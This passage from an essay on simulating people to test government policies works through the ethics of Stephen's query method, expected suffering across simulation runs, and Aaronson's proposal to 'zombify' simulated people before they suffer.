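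The saving applies only if the answer is yes. In the earlier example with 100 queries, the simulation then runs with a total probability of 0.01. If the answer is no, the probability that it runs rises from 0.0001 in the first round to 0.71 in the last, and these probabilities add up to about 28 full runs.

Stephen's method should therefore use "yes" to mean that the policy is painful. If the answer is "no", the simulation runs many times, but its inhabitants have pleasant lives. This works well if nobody suffers under a good policy.

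Real policies nearly always hurt somebody, so the government would learn little by asking whether a policy hurts anyone at all. It could ask instead whether the policy hurts more than 1,000 people.

| Number of people the policy hurts | Answer | Expected victims in one ordinary simulation | Expected victims with 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Yes | 5,000 | 50 |
| 900 | No | 900 | About 25,000 |

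Here each person's suffering is weighted by the probability of the run, and if a person suffers in two runs, both count. The method protects people from the worse policy but multiplies the suffering under the milder one. The machine also has to uncompute each run to preserve the interference, so the last figure doubles if people suffer as much in backward runs as in forward ones.

If Aaronson's condition is correct, the government could run a coherent simulation once and read the answer. Stephen's precaution helps only if coherent minds can suffer, and in that case it can easily do more harm than good.

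In his reply, Aaronson considered a simpler safeguard for an ordinary simulation. The program could watch for suffering and "zombify" anyone about to suffer, removing the feeling without changing the person's behaviour. He then asked how confident we could be that the suffering had ever been there if a few lines of code could remove it.

A functionalist would say that no such code could exist. Pain makes people pull away, cry out, remember what hurt them and plan to avoid it. Code that kept all of those processes would keep the pain too, and code that removed some of them would change what people did, so the simulation would no longer show how they would respond to the policy.
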